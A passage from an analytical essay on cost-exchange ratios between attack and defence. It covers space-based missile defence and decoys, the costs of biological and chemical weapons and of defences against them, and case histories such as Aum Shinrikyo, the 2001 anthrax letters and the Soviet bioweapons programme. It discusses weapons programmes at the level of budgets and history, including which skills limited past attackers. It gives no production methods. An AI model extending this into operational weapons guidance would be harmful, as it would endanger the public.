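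The panel's own calculation, based on older cost data, put the first deployment of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each of ten missiles. That is 500 to 900 times the cost of a $20 million missile, a ratio the panel rounds to 1,000. The panel adds that the comparison would remain highly unfavourable to the defender even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

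All these figures assume that the attacker launches everything at once. Satellites keep moving, and in the panel's constellations unused ones would restore coverage within about 200 seconds. If the attacker launched slowly, the whole fleet would come into range in turn. If all 7,800 of CBO's satellites eventually fired, two at each missile, the fleet could engage 3,900 missiles at about $190 million per missile, roughly the price of a Sentinel.

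| Basis of the estimate | Defender's cost per missile | Ratio, $20 million missile | Ratio, $200 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's space layer, ten missiles at once | $74 billion | 3,700 | 370 |
| CBO's satellites only, for an eleventh missile | $66 billion | 3,300 | 330 |
| American Physical Society, first deployment only | $10–18 billion | 500–900 | 50–90 |
| CBO's space layer, if every satellite gets a shot | $0.19 billion | about 10 | about 1 |

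So most of the ratio comes from the attacker's freedom to choose when to launch. An attacker will nearly always use that freedom, especially if it fears losing its remaining missiles on the ground. Distance between attackers helps the defender, because missiles launched from widely separated countries would come within range of different satellites. A fleet built to stop ten missiles from North Korea could therefore also engage ten from the Middle East at little extra cost, which is an exception to the rule that a defender must match the combined spending of all its opponents.

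The table also leaves out some of the attacker's costs, such as warheads, crews and, for the cheaper missile, silos. It omits ground-based interceptors too, which look much cheaper. Stein and colleagues report that the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, the smaller interceptor in CBO's design, will cost about $30 million in 2027. Two would cost $60 million, less than a third of the price of a Sentinel and three times that of a Minuteman III. If each missile carried one warhead and nothing else, and two shots were enough to stop it, the cost of ground-based defence might come close to that of the missiles it stopped, at least before counting the radars.

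### Decoys

Missiles can carry decoys as well as warheads. After the engines stop, a warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow it down, a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a warhead weighing several hundred kilograms. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys.

Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine balloons that the defender cannot distinguish from it. Firing two SM-3s at each object takes 20 interceptors and $600 million, ten times the cost without decoys. Each further balloon costs the defender $60 million and the attacker almost nothing. The American Physical Society panel points out that the second shot may not help much, because a sensor that has mistaken a balloon for a warhead once will probably do so again.

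Light decoys burn up or fall behind the warhead when they enter the atmosphere, but by then only about ten seconds remain before the warhead explodes. A defender who waits until then has to base interceptors close to whatever they protect, and so must buy a separate set for each city.

The quality of North Korea's decoys is uncertain. American intelligence agencies think it has probably developed some, but it has not demonstrated its more advanced methods of evading defences, such as manoeuvring warheads, in long-range tests. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the US Missile Defense Agency, which builds these systems, disputed the panel's pessimism when the first edition of the study appeared. However, the panel's case relies on the simple physics of a balloon in a vacuum rather than on secret knowledge of North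 Korean engineering, and a country that can build an intercontinental missile can probably also make balloon decoys.

The main reason to put interceptors in space is to hit a missile while its engines are burning, before it releases decoys. CSIS (2022), a Washington research institute, notes that even well-known critics of America's existing missile defences have favoured some form of interception during this boost phase. The defender can choose ground-based interceptors, which are fairly cheap but may fail against decoys, or space-based ones, which avoid most decoys but cost tens of billions of dollars for each attacking missile.

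### The Nitze criterion and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side only two small defensive sites, later reduced to one with at most 100 interceptors. They reasoned that if one country built defences, the other would build more missiles, leaving both poorer and no safer. Worry about defences had already contributed to the growth of both arsenals, but it cannot have been the only cause, since both sides kept adding warheads for years after the treaty had almost entirely ruled out defences.

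President Ronald Reagan reopened the question in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Two years later his adviser Paul Nitze set out conditions that any new defence should meet before the United States deployed it. The defence had to be able to survive a direct attack, and adding to it had to be cheaper than adding the weapons needed to overcome it. The second condition became known as the Nitze criterion. In the terms used here, it requires a cost-exchange ratio below 1.

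The programme's best candidate was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, much like the space layer of Golden Dome. In 1990 two of its advocates, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, argued that it would pass Nitze's test and proposed a trial of 100 interceptors for $1 billion. In their calculation, the interceptors had 600 seconds to reach a Soviet SS-18, because they thought the missile took that long to release the last of its ten warheads.

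Stein and colleagues find this far too generous. Russia later sold a space launcher built from the SS-18, and its published data imply that the engines burn for about 245 to 264 seconds. An interceptor that arrived after 595 seconds might hit its target and still let nine of the ten warheads through. If the interceptors needed 30 seconds to fire and had to arrive before the engines stopped, the formula above implies that the system would need six to seven times as many satellites as it would with a 600-second window. Brilliant Pebbles also did badly on Nitze's other condition. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles at about a fortieth of their cost. The government cancelled the programme in 1993.

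The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat that missile defence should meet. Russia has since announced several weapons that it calls answers to American defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, which avoid interceptors designed to hit warheads in space. China is building hundreds of new silos. Analysts disagree about how far American defences caused either build-up, but both countries have added weapons faster than the United States has added reliable defences.

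### Objections to the estimate

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about its largely secret design, and he puts the cost at $185 billion. CBO, which does not claim to have costed his plan, calls its study "one illustrative approach", according to PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO says the official figure may cover fewer years, a smaller system or only part of the funding. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, has published estimates from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the number of interceptors in space.

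Even at Guetlein's figure of $185 billion, defence would still cost more than attack. If that money bought a system that could engage ten missiles at once, the cost would be $18.5 billion per missile engaged, about 90 times the price of a Sentinel. To bring the cost per missile down to the price of a Sentinel, the system would have to stop more than 900 missiles launched together.

The more serious uncertainty is the price of a satellite. Stein and colleagues found figures from $1.3 million to more than $110 million in past programmes and proposals. They used the lowest in their own calculations to favour the defender, though they called it unlikely to be achieved. At that price, engaging CBO's eleventh missile would cost about $4 billion instead of $66 billion, and the ratio of that cost to the price of a $200 million missile would fall from 330 to about 20. Supporters hope for savings of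 this kind. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025), for instance, suggests that space-based interceptors may now be viable. But Guetlein has conceded that they may prove too expensive to build, as Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reports. Dropping the interceptors would remove most of the cost, but also the only layer that acts before an attacker can release decoys.

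### Is a limited defence worth having?

A defence that fails Nitze's test can still be worth buying. The test matters most when a rival can and will respond by building more missiles, as Russia or China could. It matters less for defence against an accidental launch or an enemy already building all the missiles it can.

The damage from a nuclear attack also justifies very high spending. The American Physical Society panel says that one warhead exploding over a large American city could kill a million people. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so the loss from ten such explosions would be $100 trillion. A $1.2 trillion system that reliably stopped a ten-missile attack would therefore pay for itself if the chance of such an attack over 20 years were just above 1 per cent.

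This depends on the word "reliably" and on North Korea stopping at ten missiles. North Korea's economy is a small fraction of the American defence budget, so the United States could afford a high cost-exchange ratio, but not one this high. If North Korea added five missiles at $20 million each, it would spend $100 million. At CBO's prices, the United States would have to spend another $330 billion to engage them all at once. Even a thousandfold advantage in wealth would not be enough to keep pace. The War Zone quotes CBO's warning that deploying the system could prompt regional adversaries to build more missiles or better countermeasures.

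Some of the value of a partial defence is political. It might make an attacker less confident of success, or give a president more freedom in a crisis. The physicists acknowledge these possible benefits but leave them out of their study, and nobody has a good way to put a price on them.

### What combat has shown

Supporters of missile defence often point to its successes in the Middle East. The largest test in the panel's review was on 13 April 2024, when Iran fired about 120 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. About half the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the 60 or so that remained, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away to count as hits, so the defenders probably intercepted between 60 and 80 per cent. They had advance warning and help from several countries. The damage was slight, partly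 because air bases are hard to destroy.

This was a good result against ordinary explosives, but it would not be good enough against nuclear weapons. Even if a defence had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile, with independent outcomes, it would stop all ten missiles of a salvo only about 11 per cent of the time. The Iranian missiles, which flew about 1,000 km at some 3 km a second, were also easier targets than intercontinental warheads, which travel ten times as far at more than twice the speed. Most of the interceptors used in the region also work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless.

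Israel's Iron Dome has a claimed success rate of 80 to 90 per cent against the small rockets it engages, but it engages only about half of those fired at the area it protects. Early battlefield claims also call for some caution. During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials praised the Patriot system for shooting down Iraqi missiles, but a congressional investigation later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few.

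Interceptors have hit ballistic missiles in combat, which some early critics doubted they could do, but they are still expensive. The price of an SM-3 Block IIA has risen from about $27 million to nearly $30 million since 2025, even though the navy has been buying it for years. A defender that uses interceptors against conventional attacks also has fewer left for a nuclear one.

### The cost of becoming a nuclear power

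Comparisons between the cost of a missile and the cost of an interceptor assume that the attacker already has nuclear weapons, which are very expensive to develop. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost the United States about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money. More than four fifths of that went on the factories that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, the fissile materials used in bombs. About 4 per cent went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Knowing how a bomb works therefore does little to reduce the cost of making one.

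Later programmes were cheaper, because their scientists at least knew that a bomb was possible, but they were still large undertakings for a state. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, about 20 years after it started the reactor that supplied the plutonium, and it needed another decade or so to build missiles that could reach the American mainland. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no private group has ever made one.

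As with Country A in the earlier example, the first weapon is very expensive and each further one is much cheaper. The cost-exchange ratio therefore makes denial look hopelessly expensive only against a country that has already paid the entry cost. The entry cost provides most of the protection against everyone else, at no charge to the defender, and leaves the defender with a handful of nuclear opponents instead of thousands.

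The cost barrier has two weaknesses. First, a group that stole a finished weapon, or enough fissile material for one, would avoid most of the cost. It would also be unlikely to deliver the weapon by intercontinental missile, so a $1.2 trillion missile shield might do nothing to stop the attack. Second, North Korea has shown that even a poor country can afford to build nuclear weapons if its government is willing to let the population go without.

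## Published cost comparisons for biological and chemical weapons and the defences against them

The price of fissile material keeps most countries, and so far every private group, from building nuclear weapons. Biological and chemical weapons need no fissile material. Writers have long called biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb", which implies that an attacker could cause damage on a nuclear scale for very little money, while the defender would still have to pay to protect a whole population.

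### A dollar per square kilometre

In the best-known comparison, causing mass civilian casualties across one square kilometre costs about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve agents and $1 with biological weapons. Authors usually credit these figures to a panel of experts that reported to the United Nations in 1969.

The United Nations published the panel's report as *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969). Its chapter on economics contains no price per square kilometre. The experts concluded that these weapons were "not a cheap substitute" for other kinds, because a country would have to buy them on top of its conventional forces. The popular figures may come from material that others sent to the panel, but that is only a guess. For example, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute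 (SIPRI) gave the experts early drafts of its own study in February 1969.

The panel did make its own comparison, in which a single strategic bomber would carry a one-megaton nuclear bomb (equal to a million tons of TNT), 15 tons of nerve agent or 10 tons of a biological agent. *Introduction to Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Harigel, 2001) gives the area affected and the harm to unprotected people. *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a N.Z. Press Association news report from July 1969, gives the investment each weapon would require over several years. The last column of the table divides the investment by the area.

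| Weapon | Area affected | Harm to unprotected people | Investment | Investment per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 300 km² | 90% killed | $5–10 billion | $17–33 million |
| Chemical | 60 km² | 50% killed | $1–5 billion | $17–83 million |
| Biological | 100,000 km² | 25% killed, 50% ill | $1–5 billion | $10,000–50,000 |

On the panel's numbers, biological weapons are 330 to 3,300 times cheaper per square kilometre than nuclear ones. The popular ratio of 800 to 1 falls inside that range, but the panel's sums are at least 10,000 times larger than the popular ones. A dollar per square kilometre could cover little more than the agent itself, while the panel's investment covers a programme that can produce and use a weapon.

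Nearly all of the cost advantage of biological weapons comes from the area they are assumed to affect. A nuclear weapon requires at most ten times the investment of a biological one, and the two ranges meet at $5 billion, but the biological weapon's area is 333 times larger. That area, 100,000 square kilometres, is about the size of Iceland, and the experts warned that the part where people received an effective dose might be much smaller. Harigel notes that the comparison assumes the agent spreads widely and reaches people on the ground. If the attack affected 1,000 square kilometres, which the panel took as the area of a great city, the biological weapon would be 3 to 33 times cheaper per square kilometre than the nuclear one.

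The comparison also assumes that nobody has any protection, which overstates the effects of chemical and biological weapons more than those of nuclear ones. If three quarters of the people in the area had filtered air or effective treatment, the share killed by the biological weapon would fall from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. Masks would not protect people from the blast and heat of a nuclear bomb. Harigel thinks this difference is large enough that only nuclear weapons should be called weapons of mass destruction.

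### What the panel thought defence would cost

The United Nations experts also estimated that shelters, detectors, warning systems and medical care for a developed country of 100 to 200 million people would cost more than $15 billion to $25 billion. US prices have risen roughly ninefold since then, so this civil defence would cost about $135 billion to $225 billion today. That is less than a fifth of what CBO expects a national missile defence to cost, but the experts did not believe any shelter programme could give complete protection. People would need warning to reach a shelter in time, and medical stockpiles would need regular replacement because many drugs deteriorate in storage.

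The panel put the cost of a factory complex for nerve-agent munitions at about $150 million. Civil defence would cost 100 to 170 times as much. But a chemical weapons programme also needs laboratories, test grounds, depots and a means of delivery, and the panel pointed out that a squadron of modern bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. Civil defence would cost 3 to 25 times as much as the full programme, which requires an investment of $1 billion to $5 billion.

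This is probably the fairest comparison the 1969 figures allow, and it still favours the attacker. It compares whole programmes, not the effect of adding another bomber, so it does not give a cost-exchange ratio. The shelters would protect against both chemical and biological weapons and would still be there for a second attack. The experts also accepted that an attacker with modest aims might use a weapon system it already had, or a much simpler one. They thought any developing country could acquire a limited capability, though a large and sophisticated one might ruin the country.

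### Why biology may favour the attacker

The 1969 comparison has little bearing on contagious disease, which is at the centre of most current arguments. In missile defence, each additional warhead costs the attacker money. With a contagious pathogen, the attacker pays for the first infections and the disease then spreads at no further cost to the attacker, so the cost-exchange ratio stops being useful. It makes more sense to compare the cost of starting an outbreak with the cost of containing it.

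Containing an outbreak depends partly on speed. Suppose one starts with 100 infections, and each case infects two more people five days later. The total reaches about 205,000 cases after 50 days and about 210 million after 100. This calculation leaves out immunity and changes in behaviour, both of which would slow a real epidemic. A vaccine ready on day 50 could prevent nearly all the harm, but on day 100 it would come too late for most people in a large country. More money can shorten the delay, but trials and manufacturing take some time however much is spent.

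The defender must also protect far more people than the attacker needs to infect, because the attacker can choose where to start and people who are hard to reach with a vaccine can keep the disease circulating. A biological attacker may also escape detection long enough to prepare a second attack, perhaps while the defender is still treating victims of the first. After the hijackings of September 2001, by contrast, the American authorities could ground every airliner and make cockpits harder to enter, which made a repeat much more difficult.

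Several recent works on AI treat biological weapons as favouring the attacker, including Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", discussed earlier, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. According to The Course Correct, people who work on biosecurity quite often call the field offence-dominant at present but hope that innovation will reverse this. The biology supports this view, but multiplication, delay and population size do not determine a particular ratio of costs. Calculating one would require the cost of a successful attack, including all the failed attempts.

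The political scientist Gregory Koblentz thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is wrong from the start. He was answering a proposal that states could replace their nuclear deterrents with non-contagious biological weapons. In *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man’s Atomic Bomb* (2015), which TRANSCEND Media Service republished, he gives three reasons why a state could not count on them:

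- Their effects are delayed and hard to predict, and no state can test them realistically without experiments on people.
- A defender can reduce the harm before, during and after an attack, with vaccines, masks, filters, early detection and treatment.
- The attacker has to keep its programme secret, because a defender who learns which agent to expect can prepare for it.

The last of these adds a burden that price comparisons omit. A state with biological weapons has to conceal them even from many of its own officials, whereas a nuclear power can display its missiles without making them easier to stop. One defector can undo years of investment in a biological programme. Koblentz mentions Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, who left the Soviet programme and described it to Western governments. He also argues that the defender need not keep every countermeasure in use all the time, since having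 them available may be enough to make an attacker doubt that an attack would succeed.

His argument works best for the case he had in mind, a government that wants to be certain of inflicting a known amount of damage in retaliation. A group that would be content with any large number of deaths needs less certainty. His reassurance about treatment concerns known diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, for which doctors already have vaccines or drugs, and would not extend to a new contagious pathogen. Koblentz still regards biological weapons as dangerous, and argues in *Pathogens as Weapons* that earlier authors concentrated on attacks against civilians and so overlooked less obvious ways these weapons threaten international security.

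### Biodefence budgets and faster vaccines

American spending on biodefence grew quickly after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. *Biosurveillance*, a review of outbreak detection systems, cites a government count of almost $32 billion between 2001 and 2007. By the early 2010s the total had reached about $64 billion, and Congress was adding some $7 billion a year, or a little over $20 per American.

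The ratio of these billions to the few thousand dollars that a set of poisoned letters might cost is meaningless, because the money was not spent to counter the letters alone and much of it also helps against natural outbreaks. Natural disease is also expensive. For example, antibiotic-resistant microbes cost the American health system about $20 billion in 2008, nearly three times the annual biodefence budget.

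The cost of detection depends heavily on how many places it covers. BioWatch, a network of air samplers in American cities, cost about $13.7 million to run in 2005, including staff, supplies and upgrades, according to figures in *Biosurveillance*. That is about 0.2% of $7 billion. But samplers protect only the places where they are installed, and the review says that installing them everywhere would be unaffordable. It also expected a planned generation of more capable equipment to raise the cost. The samplers are reusable, but each extra site needs its own, as well as people to collect and analyse the samples.

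Vaccines, by contrast, cost a lot to develop but little for each extra person. They also have to match the disease. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the first regulators authorised vaccines about 11 months later, in December. This was exceptionally quick and relied on years of earlier research into related viruses.

In September 2021 the White House proposed a plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a threat and enough doses for the whole country within 130. It would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines. That is between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year, about as much as the country was already spending on biodefence. The following year President Joe Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness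 and biodefence, but Congress did not provide it.

These are budgets for trying to reach a target, and nobody can be sure the money would have been enough. Reaching the target would not always be enough either. In the outbreak described above, 210 million people would have caught the disease by the hundredth day, so a vaccine in 100 days would work much better if something else had already slowed the spread.

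### Protection against any airborne pathogen

The biologist Kevin Esvelt built a defence plan around this problem in "Delay, Detect, Defend" (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He assumes that thousands of people will eventually be able to start a pandemic, and that a deliberate one could spread too fast for vaccines to stop it. He wants governments to delay the spread of dangerous knowledge and to look for new outbreaks by sequencing the genetic material in samples without deciding in advance what to search for. The last part of the plan is protective equipment for essential workers and lamps whose ultraviolet light inactivates microbes in the air.

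All of these defences can be used before anyone has identified the pathogen. A particle filter traps an airborne virus because of the virus's physical properties, so it also works against unknown viruses. Respirators and air-cleaning equipment can therefore be used again in the next outbreak, whereas a vaccine may be useless against a different pathogen.

Whether such a defence is also affordable depends on prices and on how many people need it. If 50 million essential workers each needed a respirator, reusable rubber ones at $40 each would cost $2 billion, plus replacement filters. Giving the same workers one $1 disposable mask a day would cost $15 billion over a 300-day pandemic, and the stock would then be gone. Reusable respirators for all 340 million Americans would cost about $14 billion, or two years of biodefence spending at the rate of the early 2010s.

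Cleaning indoor air costs more because there is so much of it. American offices, shops, schools and other commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. If cleaner air cost $1 per square foot over ten years, including installation and electricity, covering all of that space would cost about $10 billion a year. At $5 per square foot, it would cost about $49 billion a year. Both prices are assumptions, chosen to show how much the total depends on them. An actual programme might start with the most crowded buildings.

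Even the higher price looks reasonable next to the damage from a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths, illness and lost output. A ten-year programme at $49 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such pandemic in that decade by about three percentage points. It would also prevent some cases of influenza and other ordinary infections.

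Suppose half of all infections happen in buildings with treated air, and the treatment prevents 80 per cent of those. Transmission would fall by 40 per cent, so each case in the example would infect 1.2 people instead of 2. After 100 days, the outbreak would have caused about 22,500 cases instead of 210 million. It would still be growing, however, and would reach about 34 million cases after 300 days. To make it shrink, respirators or other measures would have to prevent more than a sixth of the remaining infections. Clean air alone would not end the outbreak, but it could give vaccine developers the time they need.

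This calculation favours the defender in several ways. Many infections happen at home, where treating the air in offices and shops does not help. Respirators work only while people wear them properly, and the United Nations experts noted in 1969 that long use causes physical difficulties. An attacker could respond to these defences by choosing a disease that spreads through food, water, insects or touch, which clean air would not stop. The equipment also has to be in place before an emergency, because factories could hardly supply every building in the country in the first weeks.

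Clean air still has an important cost advantage because, once a building has it, protecting against a second or third airborne pathogen adds very little to the defender's costs, while the attacker has to pay for each one.

The experts of 1969 worried that new agents might require new protective equipment and impose an even greater burden. That worry now looks exaggerated for airborne microbes, because a good particle filter works regardless of the species. It is more justified for poisonous gases, which pass through particle filters, so masks also need materials that absorb them.

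### Chemical weapons

Chemical agents do not multiply, so an attacker who wants to harm twice as many people generally needs about twice as much agent, and the means to deliver it. In this respect, chemical weapons are more like ordinary munitions than contagious disease. In the panel's comparison, the bomber's load of nerve agent affected a fifth of the area that the nuclear bomb did, and the investment per square kilometre was about the same as for nuclear weapons or higher.

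The First World War was the largest test of chemical weapons. Harigel estimates that all sides together used about 124,000 tons. The usual estimate is around 1.3 million casualties, including about 91,000 deaths, or about 95 kilograms of chemicals per casualty and well over a ton per death. On the Western Front, gas caused only about 3 per cent of all casualties. Armies issued masks and learned to fight in them, and Harigel considers gas a military failure in that war despite the suffering it caused.

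Modern nerve agents are much more toxic than the gases of 1914–18, so these averages are a poor guide to an attack on people without masks. Civilians seldom carry masks and usually have little warning. But a chemical attack does not grow from a few cases into millions, as an epidemic can, so the cost of treating victims and clearing the area, though it may be high, is roughly proportional to the size of the attack.

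Chemical weapons are also expensive for a state to destroy. In 1985 the US army expected to spend $1.7 billion destroying its stockpile of about 31,000 tons of agent. By 2001 the estimate had risen to $15.7 billion, or about $500,000 per ton, with another $15.1 billion for buried weapons and other material outside the stockpile. The United States did not finish destroying its declared stockpile until 2023. The builders of the stockpile had not included disposal in its cost, and a terrorist group would never pay for it.

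### Comparing like with like

In the 1969 estimates, the same defence costs 100 to 170 times as much as the weapon if only the factory is counted, but 3 to 25 times as much if the full programme is counted. The popular figure of $1 per square kilometre appears to leave out nearly everything except the agent, whereas a defender's budget normally includes salaries, buildings, storage, training and maintenance. Dividing such a budget by the price of an ingredient would make almost any weapon look far cheaper than the defence against it. The same method would make nuclear weapons look expensive to build and conventional explosives look like an overwhelming threat, because nuclear material is expensive and conventional explosive is cheap.

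Defenders can make the same mistake in reverse. In today's money, the panel's biological weapons programme would cost about $9 billion to $45 billion, and respirators for 50 million workers would cost $2 billion. Protection then seems to cost 4 to 22 per cent as much as the programme. But respirators are only one part of a defence, and these would leave everyone except those workers exposed.

A sound comparison covers a complete programme on each side and specifies the harm the defence is supposed to prevent. For chemical weapons, the available figures suggest an attack on unprotected civilians costs less than protecting all of them, but by a much smaller factor than in the popular comparison. The range is similar for non-contagious biological weapons, with a wide margin of error because the affected area is uncertain. The case for a severe asymmetry is stronger for a contagious pathogen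 with no existing vaccine, and it rests more on how quickly the pathogen multiplies and spreads than on cost figures.

All these figures describe what a state would spend to build a reliable weapon. A small group might accept a high chance of failure and skip most of the programme, which could make its budget thousands of times smaller, but it might also fail every time. Cost comparisons cannot settle whether success on that budget is more likely than repeated failure, because the cost of a successful attack depends on how many attempts fail.

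## Past weapons programmes, attacks and long-run records

According to the intelligence company Stratfor, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader wanted to hasten the end of the world, spent years and tens of millions of dollars on the most ambitious WMD programme that any private group has launched. Despite this spending, its biological weapons appear to have harmed nobody, though its chemical weapons killed about 20 people.

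### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult had ample money and staff. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. One estimate put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax. Its targets included the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the members who exposed themselves by accident. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain, and that even with one, several later obstacles would have stopped it.

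The chemical programme was more successful. The cult used sarin, a nerve agent, to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 12 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. More than 5,000 people went to hospital after the Tokyo attack, though many had not inhaled enough to be harmed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the main study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that the two programmes differed because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can rely much more on written instructions.

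If the cult spent $20 million on all its weapons, the lowest reading of "tens of millions", each death cost it $1 million. A month after the Tokyo attack, an American extremist killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb that cost a few thousand dollars. For these two attackers, the order was the reverse of the popular price list, in which conventional weapons cost 2,000 times as much as biological ones. But the cult's figure is an average for only one group, and a single release that killed 10,000 people would have cut it to about $2,000 per death.

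Secrecy added to the cult's costs. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing of the weapons, but the cult thought the arrests meant a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Later, after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, police collected samples. Testing them would have cost little, but nobody did so until after the subway attack.

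Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from the cult's failure that a mass-casualty biological attack may be much harder than many people claim. Bleek partly agrees, but he blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task and warns that another group might be more competent. The cult kept trying after each failure. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

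### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Postal Service Response to the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2002) counts 22 cases and five deaths. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports that, in response, laboratories ran more than a million tests on 125,000 samples and thousands of Capitol Hill workers took antibiotics for weeks.

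*Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Schmitt and Zacchia, 2012) gives the most detailed estimate of the clean-up cost, $320 million. According to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*, this paid for checks on 26 buildings and the cleaning of seven. One mail-sorting centre took a year to clean. Medical spending was about $177 million, which brings the total to about $500 million, or $100 million for each death. Another estimate of the medical and clean-up costs approaches $1 billion.

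These sums measure the cost of responding to an attack, not of preventing one. They also depend on how cautious the victims choose to be. The largest part of the medical bill came from people who began taking preventive medicine on their own initiative, and clearer advice might have saved much of that money even if no letters had been stopped. Copycats have since sent many envelopes of harmless powder, each of which can close an office for the price of a stamp. An attacker who only wants to impose costs may therefore not need a weapon.

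Nobody knows what the sender spent. The FBI concluded that he was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the letters cost Ivins little because the government had already paid for his laboratory and decades of experience. An outsider would have had to pay for both or do without them. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger from trusted insiders than of what a terrorist group could do on a small budget.

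### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928 and greatly expanded that work at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty that banned them. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) calls the programme "by far the largest and most sophisticated" of its kind. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

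No reliable budget for the programme has come to light. The defector Ken Alibek put its workforce at about 60,000 at its peak. If each worker cost only $10,000 a year in wages, supplies and upkeep, the programme would have cost $600 million a year, or $6 billion over a decade. The cost per worker is an assumption made for illustration, but it would have to be much lower for the programme to have been cheap. Some of the money paid for defence. About half the staff at Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran many of the facilities, worked on cures and antidotes, according to FAS's *Biopreparat*.

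With this money, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them by 1990. Leitenberg finds that its delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and that its stockpiles still consisted of traditional strains, although the expansion was meant to produce genetically modified ones. The programme was a serious threat because its weapons could have reached Europe and China, but it did not give the Soviet Union a cheap substitute for nuclear missiles.

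The programme also killed Soviet citizens. In the 1930s a senior scientist unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died, and the government moved his institute to an island (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

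### Why skill mattered more than materials

Few biological weapons programmes have succeeded, which is puzzling if their materials are much easier to find than fissile material. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) attributes this to the difficulty of acquiring skill and organising skilled people. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. Her case studies also cover Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo.

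Her argument relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she illustrates it with an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire crystals so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease the thread that held the crystal with oil from human skin. Even after watching him, the British scientists needed about a year to match his results.

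Biological work may need more of this knowledge than most, because living things respond to small changes in their surroundings and experience with one organism may not carry over to another. When the Soviet Union opened a new virology centre in the 1970s, it recruited leading civilian scientists and had experienced weapons scientists train them. The recruits still needed about five years to acquire the special skills. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took about two decades to reach that point.

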